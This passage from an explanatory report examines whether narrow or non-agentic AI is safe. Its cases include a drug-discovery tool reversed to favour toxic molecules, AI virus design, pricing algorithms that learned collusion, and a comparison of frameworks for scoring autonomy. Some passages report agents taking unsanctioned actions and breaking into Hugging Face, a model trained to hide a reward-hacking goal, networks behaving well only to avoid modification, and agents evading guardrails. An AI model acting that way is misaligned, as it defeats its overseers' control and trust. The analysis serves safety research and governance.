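OpenAI's and AISI's agents did harm, or tried to, by going beyond what people had asked. A system can also do harm by doing exactly what someone asks. In that case, it doesn't need goals, plans or a model of people, because the user supplies the intention and has access to the outside world.

### A drug-discovery program run in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, uses software that proposes new molecules and scores them. The software normally lowers a molecule's score if it predicts the molecule will be toxic. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how people could misuse such software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*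 (2022) quotes the scientists as saying the possibility of misuse had never struck them.

To prepare for the talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins made the software reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. The software proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on an ordinary computer from 2015. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, these included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina said the work was no different from the company's searches for drugs.

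The reversal changed only the software's target, adding no optimization power and leaving its domain, horizon and affordances the same. In Yudkowsky's terms, choosing between a penalty and a reward takes 1 bit of optimization, as does setting the switch that decides whether the world survives. The company had trained its software to predict which molecules were poisonous so that it could avoid them, and the same predictions were just as useful for finding them.

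Nobody made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted. Some probably aren't, because a search for the highest score tends to favour molecules that the scoring model overrates, as happened with the proteins that clumped together in the laboratory. Urbina and Ekins worried that they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

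Even a correct prediction is hard to turn into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to produce what had seemed possible in theory. She thought it could be too early to regulate such software when nobody had shown that it makes weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up development.

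Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors proposed remedies that apply mostly to users. Developers could check people's credentials before giving them access, or let them use a model only through an online service that limits what they can request. These measures make sense when the danger comes from the person typing the request, but they would not address the danger of a system that might act against its own operators.

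### What biological design tools can do

Other narrow systems design proteins, predict how mutations change a virus, or write whole genomes. A committee of the US National Academies assessed what such tools would add to the risk of biological attack. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reached a different conclusion for each of three possible misuses:

| Possible misuse | The committee's assessment in early 2025 |
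|---|---|
| Designing a toxin | Existing tools can do this, but the harm would probably be local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools may predict some relevant features, but data are scarce and the biology is very complex |
| Designing a virus from scratch | No tool can do this, and the committee knew of no data that could train one |

The committee also found that these tools help mainly with ideas and designs. Someone still has to physically produce what was designed, and the tools don't necessarily make that easier.

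The third conclusion soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models trained on genetic sequences had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. CAS, a scientific information service, says they built nearly 300 of the designs and obtained 16 working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the researchers had used as a model, so the work may lead to medical treatments.

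These viruses are harmless to people. After the study appeared in *Science* in August 2026, Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reported that the viruses are more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages and endanger only *E. coli*. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models involved, had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from its training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the experiment doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

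But the National Academies' committee had advised the US government to reassess the risk of weapons if a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce. Sixteen successes in about 300 attempts may not count as predictable, but that rate is much closer to predictable than the abilities the committee had described a few months earlier.

### Rating the tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built an index of how much AI biological tools could help someone do harm. They found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of them for their capabilities, their maturity and how easily people can get them (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should assess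 them case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The 13 red tools make up 23% of the 57 assessed. The researchers chose those 57 from among the most advanced, so the percentage doesn't apply to biological tools in general. The index rates what a tool could contribute to an attack if someone had the intention and the other means, and doesn't count actual attacks or failed attempts.

BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 61.5% of the high-risk tools are fully open source, which would be 8 of the 13, and that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological tools had any safeguards. Zakaria notes that developers can't recall an open-source tool after releasing it, and that many of these tools need only modest computing resources.

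The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations usually test one tool at a time, but a real project might use several AI systems together. It concludes that nobody can tell whether these evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare because they are expensive and raise legal and ethical problems. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders and customers, and researchers are working to make that screening more reliable.

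### Who gains most from a better tool?

The same report describes an unresolved debate about whether AI mostly makes experts more efficient or lets beginners do things they otherwise couldn't. The answer affects how many people could do harm and how much harm each could do.

Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers to biological work the most immediate problem. Language models and open-source biological tools can help users find research and solve practical problems that once required decades of experience. But much of that help comes from language models, which are general systems. A specialized tool that takes in one genetic sequence and returns another does little to show a beginner what to do with either.

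GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some specialized tools could extend what experts can do and make deadlier attacks possible. The number of dangerous users might then stay small while the worst harm one of them could do grows much larger. If a general model helped people use these specialized tools, both the number of dangerous users and the worst harm one could do might increase.

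A person can also cause a biological disaster without meaning to. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI will probably let more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and researchers in laboratories with few resources. They may mean well but lack the equipment and training to handle dangerous material. These users might pass background checks designed to catch would-be attackers, and they need safer laboratories more than closer surveillance.

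### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Narrow optimizers can also do harm without misuse or a laboratory accident. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competing firms normally would, even though they couldn't communicate.

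Each algorithm used a method called Q-learning. It stores an estimate of how much profit each possible price will eventually bring, given the prices that it and its rivals charged recently. After every round it corrects the estimate for the price it chose:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + γ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm stores only a table of numbers, with no information about customers or competition law.

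Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while prices are high. One could earn 15 by undercutting the other for one round, but both would then earn only 5 in each of the next five rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, the seller would gain 5 now and lose later profits worth about 21.5 today. The price cut would be profitable only if the discount factor were below about 0.51. Keeping prices high therefore requires giving some weight to future profits, but only those from the next few rounds.

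In the basic version with two firms, the algorithms typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that firms could make by acting as a monopoly instead of competing. Prices also stayed above the competitive level with different numbers of firms, different costs and different demand. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do this, and few real businesses could experiment that much with live prices.

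Some evidence from real markets points to a similar effect. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that appeared to adopt it increased their profit margins if they had competitors nearby, but local monopolies did not. Where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, since a tool that only helped stations understand their customers should have helped monopolies too. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

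A small price increase can add up to a large loss across many buyers. If software raised the price of petrol by one cent a litre, a driver who buys 30 litres a week would pay about €16 more a year and might never notice. Ten million such drivers would together pay about €156 million more a year.

### Feeds that make people angrier

Social media companies rank posts partly by how likely users are to click on, share or reply to them. This is a proxy for what users want to see, and it can fail in the same way as watch time on a video site.

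In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for a group of users with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and reading those posts left users with a worse opinion of the other side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, so the ranking wasn't simply giving them what they wanted.

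Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of such posts more directly. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) so that some saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and others saw more. Volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. Feelings in the United States had changed by roughly that much over three years.

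Neither study proves that ranking algorithms cause political hostility in general. The second tested a ranking the researchers had designed, and it can't show whether the effect would last or grow over several years. But together they suggest that a system that only predicts clicks can change how people feel about one another without representing their feelings. The effect was two points, and as with petrol prices, it matters mainly because it reaches so many people, who use the same few feeds.

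### What makes the harm large or small

A chess program can also help someone do wrong, for instance by telling a tournament player which moves to make. The harm stays small because cheating at chess doesn't lead to much else. The cases differ in what the output affects, what skill a harmful use demands, what physical work remains and how many people are exposed:

| Narrow system | What its output affects | Skill needed to do harm | Physical work still needed | What determines the scale |
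|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | The result of a game | Little | None | How many people cheat |
| Search for toxic molecules | Which chemicals someone might make | High | Making and testing them | What one malicious group can produce |
| Genome design | Which viruses someone might build | High | Building and testing them | Whether the result can spread |
| Pricing software | What customers pay | Little | None | How many sellers use it |
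| Feed ranking | What people read | None beyond running the site | None | How many people use the site |

A virus is unusual because it can make its own copies. A toxin harms only the people it reaches, so the National Academies' committee expected an attack with a newly designed toxin to remain local. The number of people a pricing or ranking system affects depends on how many customers or users the company has.

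### Does strength matter here?

A stronger chess program would hardly help a cheat, since existing programs already beat every human opponent, but a stronger biological tool could make a large difference. The National Academies' three misuses range roughly from designing a single molecule to designing an entire virus. A tool could become capable of all three without becoming an agent or learning anything about people. It would still take in biological data and return a design. This supports the weak quantity view.

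How much danger a better tool adds depends on what else an attacker needs. Suppose an attack requires both a design that works and the ability to carry it out, and that a new tool raises the chance of a working design from 1% to 50%:

| Attacker's chance of carrying out a working design | Chance of success with the old tool | Chance of success with the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
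| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |

The tool makes success 50 times as likely in both rows, but only the first attacker is now a serious threat. A further improvement, from 50% to certainty, would only double either figure. After that, a stronger tool would add to the danger only by designing something more harmful.

For bacteriophages, laboratory work already seems to be the main obstacle. CAS reports that as genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the computation needed to produce them. A more accurate model could reduce that number because fewer of its designs would fail, so a stronger optimizer may reduce laboratory work as well as improve the design.

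The danger also depends on what the optimizer is good at. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model trained on detailed biological data can design new bacteriophages, so the computing power behind a tool may be a poor guide to its danger. A pricing algorithm that got better at finding profitable prices might cost customers more, but a feed that got better at predicting which posts people would later be glad to have read might do less harm than current feeds.

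A tool can become more dangerous without changing. The National Academies' committee expected that better automated laboratories might make it easier to build and test designs. In the example above, that would move an attacker from the second row of the table towards the first, with the same software that an earlier assessment may have rated as safe.

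## Do narrow and non-agentic systems stay that way?

A narrow tool can become a different kind of system if developers let it act on its own results, connect it to an agent, or train it in a way that produces planning they didn't ask for. If these changes are easy to make, building narrow tools offers less safety than it seems to, even if danger depends on the kind of optimization.

### Google Maps or an agent?

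In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky had co-founded. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. The driver is free to ignore the suggestion, and Google Maps has no reason to trick anyone.

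Karnofsky described both kinds of software as a pair of steps:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would score highest, given a fixed set of data | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain the result to the user, including likely consequences and alternatives | Carry out the action |

He believed nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he expected the same of generally intelligent AI. If such a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and a person would decide. He accepted that someone might build an agent to gain power quickly. But he thought anyone that reckless would ignore safety research anyway, so he saw better security as the remedy.

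Yudkowsky replied that explaining a result is much harder than it sounds. If someone asked Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. Programmers could ask for plans that people find clear or satisfying, but the search would then favour plans for their effect on the people reading them. A reader of Karnofsky's essay imagined a patient who asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system could answer with a hopeless prognosis, which would cost nothing and would come true by driving the patient to suicide.

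Yudkowsky also doubted that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. He thought people overlook such software because it never interrupts them, and that getting human advice usually isn't worth the trouble.

### The price of keeping a person involved

The writer Gwern Branwen develops this economic point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. As the automated part of a job gets faster, the human part takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI works on a task for nine hours and a person then spends an hour checking the result. Skipping the check would save only a tenth of the time. If the AI were 100 times faster, its work would take about five minutes, and skipping the check would make the job about 12 times as fast.

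The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Gwern writes that human partners at first improved on the programs by choosing among their suggestions, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Many of his examples are choices within a calculation or a training run, such as which part of an image to examine closely or which example to learn from next. AlphaZero makes such choices whenever it picks a position to examine, and they have no effect outside the game. So the argument is a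 good reason to expect better systems to make more choices, but only some of those choices, such as which experiment to run, require access to the world.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputed the expectation that general agents would outcompete narrower systems. Customers pay for tasks, he argued, and no single task requires every ability. A large collection of bounded services could therefore do everything a general agent could. Some of those services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any system rewriting itself.

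Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator needs to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but each job ends when the text is finished. He thought that even superhuman knowledge would not lead such a system to plan strategically. He also disagreed that stronger optimization generally brings wider abilities. If developers optimize a translator for both quality and efficiency, they remove any computation that doesn't help with translation.

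This argument is good for tasks with clear limits, but less convincing for a task such as "get this software working", where almost anything on a computer might help. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expected that someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He also worried that many services might interact in ways that resemble an agent.

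### What companies built

About eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, participants in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* disagreed about who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become surprisingly general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another expected developers to build agents unless they coordinated to avoid it, and promised to admit being very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems still couldn't take long series of actions on their own for some reason other than coordination.

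That took less than five years. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands. By 2026 METR was testing AI systems on tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Claude Code asks for permission before many of its actions, as Karnofsky would have wanted, but users can turn these requests off with a setting that Anthropic labels dangerous, an example of the pressure that Gwern described.

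Drexler was partly right about how developers would build these products, since the agents rely on separate services such as search engines, code checkers and other AI models. But a general language model usually decides which service to use and what to do with the result, and those decisions are the part of the work least like a bounded task.

Purpose-built tools have also survived. AlphaFold still predicts structures, and KataGo still plays only Go. Letting AlphaFold act on its own would make little money, because its users want structures from it. The economic pressure is mostly to automate the work people do around such a tool, such as choosing the protein, reading the prediction and deciding what to do next.

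### One line from planning to acting

In the 2021 conversations, Ngo suggested a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation, possibly imaginary, and writes a plan without carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that this could be somewhat safer than an agent pursuing goals in the real world. But someone could describe the real world to the system as if it were imaginary, then run the plan. He called such a planner "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version, because a single instruction could tell a computer to execute the output.

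In Karnofsky's terms, the extra line replaces the tool's second step with the agent's. How much this matters depends on what the system writes. A line that submits a chess program's moves to a website produces an online chess player. AlphaFold's output is a list of atomic positions, which a computer can't carry out as an instruction. But a language model can write computer commands, so very little extra software turns it into an agent:

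1. The software gives the model a goal and asks for a command.
2. It runs the command.
3. It adds the result to the model's input and asks for the next command.
4. It repeats this until the model reports that it has finished.

The loop adds hardly any optimization of its own. It lets an existing planning ability affect the world, much as in the story about the text predictor that answered with a program for running itself.

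One objection is that people can read a plan before they carry it out. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks a tool how to prevent human suffering, and it offers two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. Nobody would approve the first. Reviewing plans protects people when the plans are short and their dangers are this easy to see.

Ngo hoped to keep plans reviewable by having the system produce only a brief outline. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in how hard the plan was to find. He said a program that simply told Ngo to go and save the world would be safe but useless. A useful outline would have to come from a search through complicated facts that the reviewer hadn't considered, so the reviewer might not recognize a harmful consequence of following it.

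Reviewers also make mistakes, and these add up. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 99% of the harmful ones, they will still approve about ten harmful plans in every million they review. The number will be higher if developers train the system on reviewers' approval, because training then favours plans whose faults reviewers miss. Gwern adds that people check a tool less carefully as they come to trust it. Requests for review may also go unread, as the automated replies to GPT-6 Astra showed.

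### Specialist models inside an agent

Scientists already combine general agents with narrow models. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, several copies of a language model act as a lead researcher and a team of specialists. A human scientist asked them to design nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies, that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose the approach and devised a procedure that used a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold and the modelling program Rosetta. Two of their 92 designs were especially promising in laboratory tests, where they bound to newer variants as well as the original virus.

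The language model supplied the planning and AlphaFold supplied knowledge of protein shapes. Together they had two of the features that make a system more dangerous, although neither model had both to the same degree. A safety test of AlphaFold alone would not have revealed this.

People still made and tested the proteins, which gave them a chance to stop a harmful design, but that step can also be automated. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues reported on Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 planned chemical reactions and controlled the laboratory equipment that carried them out. The reactions were well known and the researchers supervised the work, but the model's plans led directly to physical results.

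### Planning that appears during training

Developers may also get a planner without designing one, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. If the tasks vary too much for the network to store a separate response for every situation, it may score better by comparing possible actions while it runs and choosing the one that ranks highest by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Because training selects the network for its behavior, its internal standard may differ from the one developers used to score it.

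In a 2022 video-game experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still play the game well but had learned the wrong target. This doesn't prove that they were searching internally, because a simple habit of running right would produce the same behavior.

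Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network that behaves well in training only to avoid being modified. Such a network must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, represent the fact that training is selecting it, and predict that the selection will end. These conditions require a long horizon and a broad world model. Unlike a chess network, a language model has learned about training from text.

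Researchers have since found planning inside several networks, including the one in Leela Chess Zero. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network's developers had given it no search procedure, but its internal activity represented the routes it would later push the boxes along, and changing that activity changed what it did.

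Language models plan as well. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picked a rhyming word before writing the line of poetry that would end with it. When they suppressed its plan to use "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

These experiments are strong evidence that training can produce planning. They are much weaker evidence for hidden goals, since the plans were about boxes and rhymes and served the task at hand. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers deliberately trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. So developers may be able to detect some hidden objectives, but the experiment can't show how often training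 produces them by accident.

### A predictor designed to stay one

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent agency from the start. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each one is. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true or an event will happen.

The system is supposed to take every plausible theory into account. For example, it might consider two theories about a proposed action. One has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 1% risk of serious harm. The other has a 10% chance of being right and implies a 50% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and might let the action go ahead.

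Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the system to remain a predictor:

1. Developers choose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world, so it can't improve its score by influencing events.
2. The objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.
3. When a forecast could influence its own outcome, as with an election, operators ask about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect.

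If the second point is right, more optimization would make this system safer, which contradicts the strong quantity view. Bengio and colleagues contrast the system with current AI systems, which they say tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

The three ways other systems change kind also suggest objections to this one. Real developers have limited computing power, so they can only approximate the best solution. An approximation that is right about almost everything could still contain an unwanted search or give badly wrong answers to unusual questions. Someone could also build an agent from the unmodified predictor by asking it how likely each of many actions is to achieve a goal, then automatically carrying out the action most likely to succeed.

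Non-agentic systems also face competition from ordinary agents. Bengio and colleagues don't expect everyone to stop building agents, so they suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high, without waiting for a person. But someone still has to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues say it is apparently impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. The guardrail's estimate is also a proxy for actual harm. A strong agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow may find ones that the guardrail misjudges, just as the attacker found positions where KataGo misjudged who was winning.

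The 2025 paper presents a research plan rather than a finished system. In June of that year, Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to build one, with about $30 million in funding. No one has yet tested such a predictor at the scale of the leading language models, so the claim that more computing power makes it safer remains a prediction. Even a perfect guardrail would restrain only the agents whose developers chose to install it.

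## How do frameworks and laws score performance, generality and autonomy?

A law could require developers to install a guardrail, but lawmakers would first have to decide which systems it covers. Researchers have proposed several scales that score a system's skill, breadth and independence separately. Lawmakers have mostly relied on simpler tests of whether a system is general-purpose and how much computing power went into training it.

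### Depth and breadth

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper classifies AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. Performance compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, and generality is either narrow or general.

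| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
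| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They judged ChatGPT Competent at writing short essays but Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated it Emerging overall.

AlphaZero and AlphaFold share a cell in Morris and colleagues' grid, even though one chooses actions and the other only predicts. This follows from two of the grid's principles, which are to score what a system can do regardless of the process it uses, and to score its potential regardless of whether anyone has deployed it. The grid therefore leaves out a system's world model and planning horizon, which are part of the process, and its affordances, which depend on deployment. Leaving these out makes sense for tracking progress towards AGI, but the view that danger depends on the kind of optimization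 relies on them.

The grid's two dimensions, performance and generality, also depend on each other, because generality means the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Suppose a model reaches the 50th percentile on 70 out of 100 tasks, and the 90th percentile on 30 of those 70. It is general by the Competent standard but not the Expert one. Training that raised all its scores a little would make it look more general even if it learned no new kind of task.

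*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Morris and colleagues' framework with making generality explicit and giving autonomy a clear place. But it points out that the percentiles need a more exact definition, and that the choice of benchmarks remains linked to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems on the scale. Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, but there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels.

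### Who is in charge, and who could be

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance and generality. Their levels describe who leads the work when people use a system, and run from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The paper associates different risks with each level, such as too much trust in a consultant and misaligned goals in an agent. Its example of the expert level is using AI for scientific discoveries such as protein folding, while practising chess with a program is one level lower. This order would seem backwards if autonomy meant acting alone, because AlphaFold does nothing until someone gives it a protein sequence.

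*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that people generally define autonomy either as the absence of human oversight or as the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment. A thermostat can run for years without oversight but adapts to almost nothing, while a very capable agent might need permission for every step.

Numerical autonomy scores can still be ambiguous. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires simple automation, at its lowest level, to score at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted workflows. Language-model agents, one level up, need only 0.5 because their tasks are less predictable. Without knowing the tasks, a reader comparing the two scores would conclude that the script was more autonomous.

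Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid some of this confusion by defining autonomy only through the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts when the user directs it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only about risky actions or others chosen in advance |
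| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the user watches and can stop it |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates all five of its levels with the same model, tools and request, to show that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, turning off Claude Code's permission requests moves the user from approver to observer without making the model more capable.

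This scale measures only the autonomy designers intend. OpenAI intended each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone. The level a developer assigns to an agent is a poor predictor of what the agent will do if it gets around its restrictions.

### Scoring an agent's surroundings

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapt their autonomy levels, which run from 0 to 5, from a scale for self-driving cars. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through breaking a goal into parts, to generating new goals without limit. They suggest estimating it from the length of the tasks a system can complete, which METR's time horizon measures. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also criticized Morris and colleagues for treating generality as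 either narrow or general, and that they proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

Efficacy is the property closest to the view that danger depends on the kind of optimization a system does. It combines how much control an agent has over its environment with how much that environment matters to people. In a "mediated" environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through people.

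| Control over the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only observe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, each step down or to the right in the table adds one point, so a program with complete control of a simulated game gets the same score as a robot with minor control over physical objects. If the strong kind view is right, it would be better to multiply control by stakes, so that complete control of something with no stakes scores 0, however strong the program is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power and accept that the weights may need to change.

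An agent on the internet doesn't fit neatly into any of the three columns. The agents that broke into Hugging Face changed real servers, so their environment wasn't simulated. It wasn't mediated either, because no person carried out their instructions, and they didn't handle physical objects. A fourth column for computer networks would cover most of the incidents involving general agents so far.

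Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the properties affect one another. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. A model's profile can also vary greatly with its tools and environment, so a regulator who scored only the model could miss most of the danger.

### Three properties in one system

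In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that systems strong in all three pose the greatest danger, and that people can get much of what they want from AI with systems strong in only one or two. His proposed rules become stricter the more of these properties a system is strong in. He would also cap the computing power used to train any system.

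Like Carlsmith's conditions, this approach treats danger as the result of a combination of properties. But generality is a looser requirement than Carlsmith's strategic awareness, since a system could handle many kinds of task without using any knowledge of power over people.

The table below applies these scales to AlphaZero, AlphaFold and a current general agent, such as a language model that can run code and browse the internet. The two scores marked with an asterisk come from the frameworks themselves. The others are this report's own scores, based on the frameworks' definitions.

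| Scale | AlphaZero | AlphaFold | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: performance and generality | Superhuman, narrow* | Superhuman, narrow* | General; level varies by task |
| Feng and colleagues: user's role | Observer during a game | Operator | Any, depending on its settings |
| Aguirre: strong properties | Intelligence and, within a game, autonomy | Intelligence | Increasingly all three |
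| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 1 or 5 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | 1 to 3 | 0 or 2 | About 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: goal complexity | 2 | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: generality | Low | Low | High |

Several entries depend on how one reads the definitions. AlphaZero has full autonomy if the scale covers only the task of playing the game, but restricted autonomy if it covers tasks in general. AlphaFold scores 0 for efficacy if a prediction is just an observation, and 2 if it counts as a minor influence on the scientists who read it. AlphaZero could tie with the general agent on efficacy, which suggests that this score is a poor guide to danger.

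### Do the scores predict harm?

Most of these scales separate AlphaZero and AlphaFold from general agents, which fits the view that danger depends on the kind of optimization. But the researchers who designed the scales already knew how these systems worked, so this is weak evidence that a score could predict harm from an unfamiliar system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their efficacy scores as rough guides for use before deployment, and say that judging a particular system requires a more detailed assessment.

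In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of seven models, nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5. Yet Feng and colleagues' scale would put all seven at about the same level, and their efficacy would also be similar, because they faced the same kind of challenge with the same internet access. Mythos 5's greater skill and the links between its runs may explain some of the difference. But a model's willingness to stay within its limits probably matters too, and none of the four frameworks has an axis for it.

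Narrowness can also be a misleading sign of safety when the danger comes from a user. Most of these scales would give low scores for generality and autonomy to the biological tools that RAND rated as high concern.

### What European and American rules measure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases many of its rules on how people use a system, for example to screen job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

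In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that turn this definition into a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text, and its developers used more than 10²³ operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model that meets the compute threshold but can only play games or model the weather doesn't count as general-purpose.

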